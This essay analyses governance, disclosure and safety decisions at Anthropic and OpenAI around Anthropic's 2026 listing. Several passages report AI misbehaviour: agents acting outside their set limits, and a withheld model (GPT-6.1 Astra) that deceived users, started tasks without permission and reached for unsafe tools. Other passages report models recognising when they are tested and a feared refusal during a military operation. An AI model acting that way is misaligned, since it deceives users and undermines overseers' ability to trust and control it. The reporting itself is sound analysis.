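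The size of Anthropic's computing commitments may be the most useful disclosure for judging its mission. Early accounts of the filing gave totals that seem to cover different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases. *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cited Reuters, reported at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. A week later, Anthropic put all its purchase commitments and leases, including recently signed ones, at $895.4 billion.

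The total was about $901 billion by the time of the listing, according to the Austrian finance site finanzen.at. About $71 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. The company had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could survive a pause. But outsiders can now see that a long pause would be very expensive, which they could not have worked out from run-rate revenue and press releases.

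The filing also gave the public its first detailed account of executive pay. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.41 million. Each total included $1.15 million from the June 2025 share buyback, according to Financial Express. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay departing co-founders up to 24 months of base salary in certain circumstances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Dario Amodei would receive less than $2.8 million at his latest salary of $1.38 million. Some of his shares would also vest early, but the salary payment alone would hardly deter a board that wanted to dismiss him.

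The directors' pay matters more for control. Anthropic had no formal policy for paying outside directors until September 2026. From the 2027 annual meeting, each will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, Financial Express reported. The trustees hold no shares, but directors they elect will receive most of their basic pay in shares. As Bebchuk and Tallarita would predict, this gives those directors some reason to favour investors. The money may matter little, though, to directors as wealthy as Hastings.

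US rules also require a listed company to disclose sizeable dealings in which its directors, executives, their close relatives or large voting shareholders have a material interest. A large stake alone doesn't bring a shareholder under this rule if all its stock is non-voting. Anthropic's dealings with its backers were still too important to leave undisclosed. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47% of its 2025 revenue, according to 24 Chasa. While the SEC was reviewing the prospectus, Google also agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion. Google is Anthropic's competitor, shareholder, lender, supplier and sales channel.

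Anthropic's confidential drafts became public with the October filing and show how its control terms changed. The Legal 500 found no founder share in the first draft, which left control with the trust. Anthropic added one, the Class F share, in a later amendment. The filing also shows that if the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so ordinary shareholders would in effect decide. A tie is impossible with seven members voting, but could happen if six or four founders remain.

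### Safety risks and what remains hidden

Anthropic already published safety policies and test reports for its models when it was private. Its prospectus added more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026). The company warned that departures, fast growth or pressure from competitors could cause it to drift from its mission, according to Newmoney's Greek article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

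Rijo found a more specific warning in the November amendment that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety rules into effect. This is useful information about a technology that worries many people, and Anthropic had good legal reasons to disclose it before selling shares.

But the quality of the disclosure is uneven. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also found a claim that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up AI research. Investors learn from this how Anthropic hopes to make money, and the public learns that one of the most worrying uses of AI is central to the business.

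The SEC's staff check whether a company describes itself clearly and can support what it says, not whether its products are safe. The Legal 500 infers from the drafts that the staff made Anthropic drop a claim of the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history. Nobody had a comparable duty to test Anthropic's safety claims.

Several things that would help outsiders judge Anthropic's control structure remain private or hard to obtain:

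- The SEC normally releases its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after a filing takes effect, which in this case means mid-December at the earliest.
- The full trust agreement was still secret in early October.
- Outsiders have no record of how individual founders vote in the Founder LLC, or of the advice that trustees give the board.
- Accounting rules don't require a lab to separate spending on safety from its other research costs.

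### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI is in some ways more open than an ordinary private company because it has a nonprofit at the top, and American nonprofits must make their annual tax returns public. These returns list officers' pay, grants and related organisations, and describe the nonprofit's mission. Observers noticed in the return for 2024 that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from that description. But a return covers the nonprofit's own finances, not the full accounts of the business below it. It can also arrive more than ten months after the end of the year it covers.

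OpenAI's charter and its agreement with California are public too, and they show the Foundation's main powers. The best evidence of the safety committee's work came from the Musk trial, where Kolter testified about delayed models. He might never have said this publicly if Musk had not sued. Witnesses can be unusually frank in court because they are under oath, but the parties choose evidence to win the case, and they stop producing it when the case ends.

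To judge OpenAI's finances, the public depends on leaks and the figures the company chooses to release. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was making $2 billion a month in revenue and selling advertising faster, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has projected $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. Without full accounts, outsiders can't tell how much it costs OpenAI to earn that revenue or what assumptions support the forecast.

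| Subject | Anthropic before its prospectus | Anthropic after its prospectus | OpenAI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Selected sales figures and leaks | Full accounts, with audited annual figures | Selected sales figures and leaks |
| Computing commitments | Announcements and partners' filings | Totals, payment dates and main suppliers | Announcements and partners' filings |
| Executive pay | Mostly unknown | Salaries, shares, benefits and severance | Partly visible in the nonprofit's tax returns |
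| Related-party dealings | Press reports and partners' filings | Disclosure that securities rules require | Press reports and court evidence |
| Control terms | Charter and company summaries | Detailed terms and earlier drafts | Charter, state agreements and reported bylaws |
| Safety risks | Safety policy and model test reports | The same, plus warnings to investors with legal liability | Safety policy and model test reports |

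OpenAI has presumably written much of the missing material for its draft prospectus, so publishing it would take little extra work. It may have commercial reasons for waiting, but those don't justify keeping contracts about the Foundation's safety powers private.

### What shareholders gain from a listing

Under current US practice, a listed company must file quarterly accounts, an audited annual report and prompt notices of certain major events. Before each annual meeting, it must also disclose executive pay and related-party dealings. If Anthropic is listed, the public should learn from its filings, rather than from leaks, when its computing commitments double or a director resigns.

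Investors can also sue over false statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares issued under a prospectus can recover losses if it contained a material misstatement or left out something important, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Investors who buy shares from a private company can sue for fraud, but they usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

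Careful wording limits this protection. In its filing, Anthropic described the trust as "intended to operate as" an independent body whose trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Few of the current trustees specialize in AI safety. A shareholder who sued over the description would have to show that it was misleading despite the word "intended" and that the trustees' backgrounds mattered to investors.

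The timing of share sales may weaken the protection further. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a person suing under Section 11 must show that their shares were covered by the registration statement they say was misleading. Because Anthropic's staff could sell existing shares on the first day, someone who bought on the Nasdaq may find this hard to prove. Buyers who received shares directly in the offering can prove it more easily.

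Shareholders in listed companies can also put proposals on the annual meeting agenda. The long-standing federal rule requires them to have held at least $25,000 of voting stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, so someone who first bought shares at Anthropic's listing would have to wait until November 2027. The SEC has been considering changes that could make proposals harder to submit. Most proposals are only requests to the board, even when they pass, but the company has to answer them publicly.

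Delaware gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's records, and a listing also makes that right easier to use because anyone can buy shares. Private companies have to allow inspections too, although many ask staff to waive the right. But in 2025, Delaware restricted inspection mostly to formal records, such as board minutes and papers given to directors. A shareholder investigating the release of a dangerous model could probably find out what the board had read about it, but would rarely get the engineers' emails.

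### What a controller can block or weaken

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they can defeat any shareholder proposal. A proposal could still embarrass them, because outsiders could subtract the founders' votes and see how the other shareholders voted.

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to decide executive pay and board nominations. It exempts a company from these rules if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. The reasoning is that a controller can choose directors anyway, so an independent nominating committee would have little power. The audit committee must still be independent.

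This reasoning fits Anthropic badly. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, yet the exemption let Daniela Amodei join the committee that must consent to one of the trust's four directors. Anthropic gave independent trustees power over the board so that they could supervise management, but that power has allowed a manager to help limit the trustees' choice. Anthropic could voluntarily restrict the committee to independent members, and the trust and the founders would keep their votes.

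Anthropic hasn't filled every committee this way. Financial Express reports that Narasimhan, whom the trust elected, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. As an independent chair, he can question the Amodeis' salaries without also setting his own, though his independence doesn't ensure tough decisions.

Courts are another check on controllers, but Delaware weakened that check in March 2025. Judges used to review the fairness of a deal with the company in which a controller had a personal interest, unless both an independent committee and the disinterested shareholders had approved it. Approval by either group is now enough for most deals, but a controller who wants to take the company private still needs both to avoid that review.

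Suppose Anthropic agreed to buy a start-up in which one of its founders had a large stake. A committee of at least two independent directors could review and approve the purchase. If the committee was informed and acted in good faith, a shareholder's lawsuit would probably fail even if the price looked high. The 2025 law also gives listed companies an advantage, which OpenAI would gain by listing. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's test of independence, courts presume the director is disinterested, and a shareholder needs substantial, specific facts to show otherwise.

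Shareholders' challenges to founder control depend heavily on whether the arrangement was made before or after they bought their stock. The Legal 500 reports that shareholders have sued in Delaware over an attempt by Cloudflare's founders to strengthen their control seven years after the internet company went public. Another suit challenges Meta's plan to issue new non-voting shares. Anthropic created its founders' share before the public bought any stock and described it on the cover of the prospectus, so its new shareholders have a much weaker complaint.

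Companies can also restrict where shareholders sue. Charters or bylaws commonly send internal disputes to Delaware's courts and claims over a prospectus to federal courts, both of which hold public trials. Shareholders would lose more under mandatory arbitration, because the hearings are private and companies often rule out class actions. The SEC said in September 2025 that an arbitration clause would no longer delay a listing. Delaware had just changed its law so that companies restricting where shareholders sue must leave at least one Delaware court open to them, though a company might argue that federal arbitration law overrides this. The Legal 500's review of Anthropic's drafts mentions no arbitration clause, but this is only weak evidence that the company doesn't have one.

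### Suing over the public benefit

A stock market listing makes it far easier for shareholders to qualify to sue over a lab's mission. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over its balancing duty if they hold 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million, according to CNA. Section 367 of the Delaware Code allows the $2 million option only at listed companies.

Before Anthropic listed, a shareholder or group would have needed 2% of the company to qualify, a stake worth about $22 billion at the offer price. They now need about 24,100 shares at that price. The employee with 60,000 vested shares could qualify on her own, and small investors could combine their holdings. At OpenAI, 2% was worth about $17 billion after the March 2026 funding round. The Foundation and Microsoft clearly hold enough, and a few other large investors probably do too, but these investors have strong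 commercial reasons not to demand a slower release.

Winning is much harder than meeting the test, because the safe harbour that the MPower ruling confirmed protects any informed, disinterested and rational decision. Judges have very few other cases to guide them, and in 2017 the online marketplace Etsy cited this legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. Even if shareholders win, the statute makes it difficult to get damages from a director without a conflict, so they would probably ask the court to order a change to the decision.

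Such an order might still help in an extreme case. Suppose a board released a model without reading a report warning that it could help people make biological weapons. The shareholders could argue that the decision was uninformed, and might find the evidence in the board's records. They would probably lose if the directors had read the report, taken advice and accepted the risk.

Shareholders who bring such a suit may also want something other than safety. The duty includes investors' financial interests, so a fund that met the same $2 million threshold could sue on the grounds that Anthropic was spending too much on its mission. The law would protect the board equally well against that claim.

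People who might be harmed by an unsafe model cannot bring such a suit unless they own enough shares. The attorneys general can act for the public at OpenAI because the Foundation is a charity, but they have no similar power over Anthropic's mission. Some public benefit corporations ask the nonprofit B Lab to certify their social and environmental practices, according to CNA, but that certification was not designed to test dangerous AI models.

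### Safety laws for listed and private labs

Some newer laws impose duties on labs because of the models they build, whether or not their shares are publicly traded. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to both companies. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. By the time they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state also receives summaries of risks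 from models that a lab uses only internally, which shareholders might never hear about.

SB 53 lets officials enforce some of a lab's voluntary promises. But the lab still writes the plan, and it can lower its own standards if it publishes the change and gives reasons. The law is therefore better at exposing weakened commitments than at preventing them. Labs may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

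California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic made about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the money alone would not change its behaviour. The publicity and the risk of repeated violations would matter more.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such dangers and give the person reporting monthly updates. The employee with the dangerous test result could rely on these rules whether or not her lab was listed, provided safety was part of her job. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect her if she goes to the press. If the lab were listed, federal law would also protect her for reporting suspected deception of shareholders,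 which might help if the lab had told investors that the model was safe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 likewise applies whether or not a lab has listed its shares. All these laws face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

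The EU AI Act goes further and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was already $33.2 billion, so the maximum based on that year will be at least $1 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

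Shareholders cannot normally do that even if they win a vote. They may also profit from the risks a lab imposes on others, a basic problem that safety laws avoid. For critics who think the public knows too little about dangerous models, these laws are therefore a better remedy than more votes for investors. They apply to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and they require labs to disclose information that accounts and annual meetings might never reveal.

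Outsiders still depend heavily on the labs' own tests and on officials with enough expertise to question them. A prospectus at least includes annual accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Regular independent audits of safety claims would give the public a similar check, provided the auditors could see models before release and did not depend on the lab for future work.

Safety laws do much less to address critics' concern that the leaders are entrenched. California can penalise a lab for breaking its published plan, and the European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but neither can replace the chief executive. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes might make that possible, though they could also use those votes to choose someone less cautious.

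## Conduct when safety costs money

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each made several decisions in which safety or principle conflicted with revenue. These are the most direct evidence of whether control protects a lab's mission, but much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies, which gain from appearing responsible.

These cases all came before the listing that gave the founders a guaranteed majority, so that majority cannot explain what Anthropic did. But the trust existed throughout the year, and the OpenAI Foundation had held its present powers since October 2025.

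### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy committed the company to stop training more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, and review by outside experts in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

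As AllMind noted, Anthropic describes itself in version 3.4, from July, as "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", though any company is free to do that.

A serious argument for the change is that less careful rivals may carry on with whatever a careful lab stops. But Anthropic gave up the obligation in a close race, exactly when keeping it would have cost the most.

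Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees should therefore have had a chance to object, but their advice is not public. Their appointees were a minority of the board in February, and they did not restore the pledge when they briefly held a majority that spring. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or disliked it but not enough to replace directors over it.

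Dropping the pledge removed a possible cost for Anthropic. The company raised $30 billion the same month at a valuation of $380 billion, and its investors may well have welcomed the new policy, though the timing doesn't show that they asked for it. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because of rivals' progress, as Fried and Reiter's account suggests, the case counts against the claim that insulation protects the mission. It would be evidence of entrenchment only if the trustees had objected and management had gone ahead anyway.

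### The dispute with the Pentagon

Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic publicly refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the government bar military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department.

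Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled under one law that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government under the other. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the second law required a hostile motive. The majority accepted as reasonable the department's fear that Claude might put lives at risk by refusing to cooperate during an operation.

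Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

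The direct loss was probably modest. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company's run-rate revenue, by its own figures, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. The indirect cost could be larger. Contractors that rely on Claude now face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic has warned investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company's stand may also have attracted staff and customers who admired it, though that benefit is hard to measure.

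This is the clearest case of Anthropic keeping to a principle under pressure. But the pressure came from a government that owned no voting shares, so the trust's power over directors was not directly relevant. The structure might have helped indirectly, because investors who wanted a settlement could not have replaced most of the board. Crediting it with the outcome would require evidence that investors pressed for a settlement and that the directors refused because investors couldn't remove them.

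### Holding back Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave access only to selected organisations. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor outside the company, thinks the trust helped.

Some of the later restrictions on Mythos aren't evidence of Anthropic's restraint, because they resulted from a government order that it opposed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic disputed the basis for the order but disabled the models for every customer until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 then returned only to a set of US organisations, according to AllMind.

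The 18-day shutdown gives a rough idea of how much interruption the company could survive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that its revenue still grew by 145% in the quarter that included the shutdown. A company growing that fast can afford a short delay, so the shutdown is weaker evidence that its leaders would accept a painful one.

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the sales it gave up by limiting Mythos. It also had commercial reasons to limit the model. If criminals used Claude to break into companies, the victims might sue and business customers might leave. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain a released model "at significant expense" after discovering a new ability. Careful testing before release can avoid that expense, so even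 a board that cared only about profit might have approved the testing.

### Training pauses at both labs

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that in July 2026, leading labs began disclosing cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside the limits set for them. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pausing some of their work.

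On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The pause may have slowed research, but it did not prevent Anthropic from launching new versions of Fable and Mythos the next day.

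OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

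The September pause had no fixed end, so it could have been much more expensive than the August one. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping while it was trying to raise money that autumn, when a lab has most reason to please investors. But it had strong ordinary reasons to stop. Researchers and government officials had been calling for closer oversight of the company, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company whose tests kept going wrong would probably suspend them whoever owned its shares.

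Both labs presented the pauses as their own decisions. No documented action by the trustees shows them requesting Anthropic's August pause. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can demand such a pause. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about delayed models, but he did so in May, before any of these events.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, it deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra had. It also started tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe, according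 to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal.

The decision had a commercial cost. GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than earlier models and could finish more demanding work without help. OpenAI abandoned the release a day before its annual developers' conference, where it has often presented new products. It was also competing with Anthropic for the same programmers. Reporter.gr describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

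But the cost was smaller than it appears. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and had added two more models to the range the week before. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and new GPT-6 models, so much of the money it had spent on training the model would not be wasted.

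The defects were also bad for business. A company that uses an AI agent to update its records does not want the agent to misreport what it changed or to access systems without permission. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within limits and avoiding "laziness", in which the model gives up when a task becomes difficult. A firm that cared only about customer satisfaction would face the same trade-off and might reasonably have made the same choice.

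Press accounts attribute the decision to the company and quote Jain, who works for management. They don't credit the Foundation's safety committee, which may have had no reason to intervene once managers had decided not to release the model. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board the same month and also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, as Stokel-Walker noted. That let him follow such decisions more closely, but the timing doesn't show that he influenced this one.

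Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for acting on its concerns but objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. His objection applies whether managers or the Foundation make the decision, since voters choose neither.

### The promise on listing day

On listing day, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed "to have confidence" that its models were safe, and he did not make this conditional on what competitors did. He added that the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve, the Hindustan Times reported.

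Anthropic had given investors a different emphasis. In its draft prospectus, it said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also said that safety work was "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Yeni Şafak quotes a further warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals, and reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. After a six-month halt in releases, Anthropic would have no models that new.

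Anthropic had already faced this conflict in September. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and ten days later the company released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report, set out Anthropic's explanation that its call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not the models it was then selling. Anthropic expected that someone would soon be able to train such models. The explanation is coherent, but it postpones the sacrifice. Anthropic had also said in June that a slowdown might benefit the world if global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). Mowshowitz read the prospectus as repeating that condition.

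The promise and the prospectus don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic could keep its promise and continue releasing models quickly as long as it always became confident quickly.

But the prospectus also gives reasons to doubt that the company could honestly be confident soon. Anthropic warned that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that models might develop faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. Amodei's promise, read strictly, would then require long delays, but Anthropic itself decides when it has enough confidence, so a loose reading would require very little.

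Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in a sample week in July. That figure doesn't show whether the company does enough safety work, since some of it needs people more than computers. But outsiders can compare it with later figures to help judge whether Anthropic directs more of its effort to safety, as Amodei said it would.

The listing has increased the financial pressure on Anthropic. AI companies' shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, according to Dagens PS, but Anthropic's shares were not yet trading. A similar essay now could reduce its staff's wealth within minutes. By 1 December the shares were below their offer price, so its managers already have disappointed shareholders to consider.

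By then Anthropic had been listed for only twelve days, too short a time to train and test a model or to show that one had been delayed for safety. The Pentagon case is relevant to the promise to resist political pressure, because Anthropic was still asking the full appeals court to overturn the designation when it listed. It also has a commercial reason to persist, since winning would remove a threat to its sales.

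### How companies with other structures have behaved

Other technology companies have turned down or postponed business for reasons of safety or principle, including some with controlling founders and some with no controlling shareholder.

| Company | Who controls the vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | In 2018, chose not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage |
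| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In 2026, delayed a Muse AI model, citing safety and security |
| IBM | Nobody | In 2020, stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition |
| Amazon | Nobody | In 2020, suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year |
| Microsoft | Nobody | In 2020, refused to sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed it |

The three companies without a controller acted during nationwide protests against police violence, when selling the technology could have damaged their reputations. Each of these sales also mattered less to them than a flagship model does to Anthropic or OpenAI. The decisions still show that a company can refuse customers on principle without a trust, a foundation or a founder's special share.

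Google's record suggests that founder control doesn't make such decisions last. Google gave up the drone contract after thousands of employees protested, and then promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. Page and Brin held a majority of the votes both times. Google also developed a capable chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but held it back, partly out of concern for its reputation. It released one within months of ChatGPT's success. As at Anthropic in February 2026, competition seems to have weakened a cautious policy that shareholders had no power to change.

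Zuckerberg disclosed Meta's delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His account supports his argument that companies can manage the danger themselves, so it calls for the same caution as Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts. If it is accurate, a conventional founder-controlled company with no special mission did roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

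### The problem of attribution

A cautious decision at a controlled lab supports the case for control only if the lab would probably have decided differently under ordinary ownership. This is especially hard to judge at Anthropic, because the people who designed its control structure, a trust, also run the company. They left OpenAI over safety before the trust existed. Their beliefs about safety could explain both the trust and the company's caution, even if the trust has never changed a decision.

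One cautious decision can prove little about whether control makes a lab more careful. Suppose a lab would hold back a dangerous model 80% of the time if control makes it more careful, and 70% of the time if control makes no difference. If an observer starts out thinking these two possibilities equally likely, seeing the lab hold back a model raises the odds that control helps by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. The observer should then be about 53% confident that control helps. Four such decisions, if independent, would raise this to only 63%. The 80% and 70% figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever ordinary companies would usually make the same choice.

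A record of a controller overruling managers would be much stronger evidence, because ordinary companies have no such controller. But a controller who agrees with managers usually leaves no public trace. If Anthropic's managers told the trustees they planned to delay a model and the trustees approved, the announcement would be the same as if the trustees had privately demanded the delay, or if nobody had consulted them.

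Defenders can fairly reply that a power may work without being used. Managers may drop a reckless plan because they expect the trustees to object, and investors may not press for faster releases because they know they would lose. This is plausible, but the power would also go unused if the trustees were too weak or too friendly to object to anything. The Los Angeles Times' critical commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that shareholders must simply have faith that the seven founders will do the right thing. Outsiders must trust the trustees in much the same way.

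Critics who allege entrenchment also lack clear evidence. Altman and Amodei both kept their jobs after the incidents of summer 2026, when some companies might have dismissed a chief executive over a comparable failure. But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, and OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than when Altman returned, so ordinary shareholders might have gladly kept both men. Their keeping their jobs would be better evidence of entrenchment if independent directors had wanted to dismiss either of them but lacked the votes.

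Kolter's testimony comes closest to separating these explanations, because he identified the committee that asked for delays. But he said nobody resisted, and outsiders don't know what managers had planned before the committee asked, so they can't tell whether it changed a decision about safety or only a release date.
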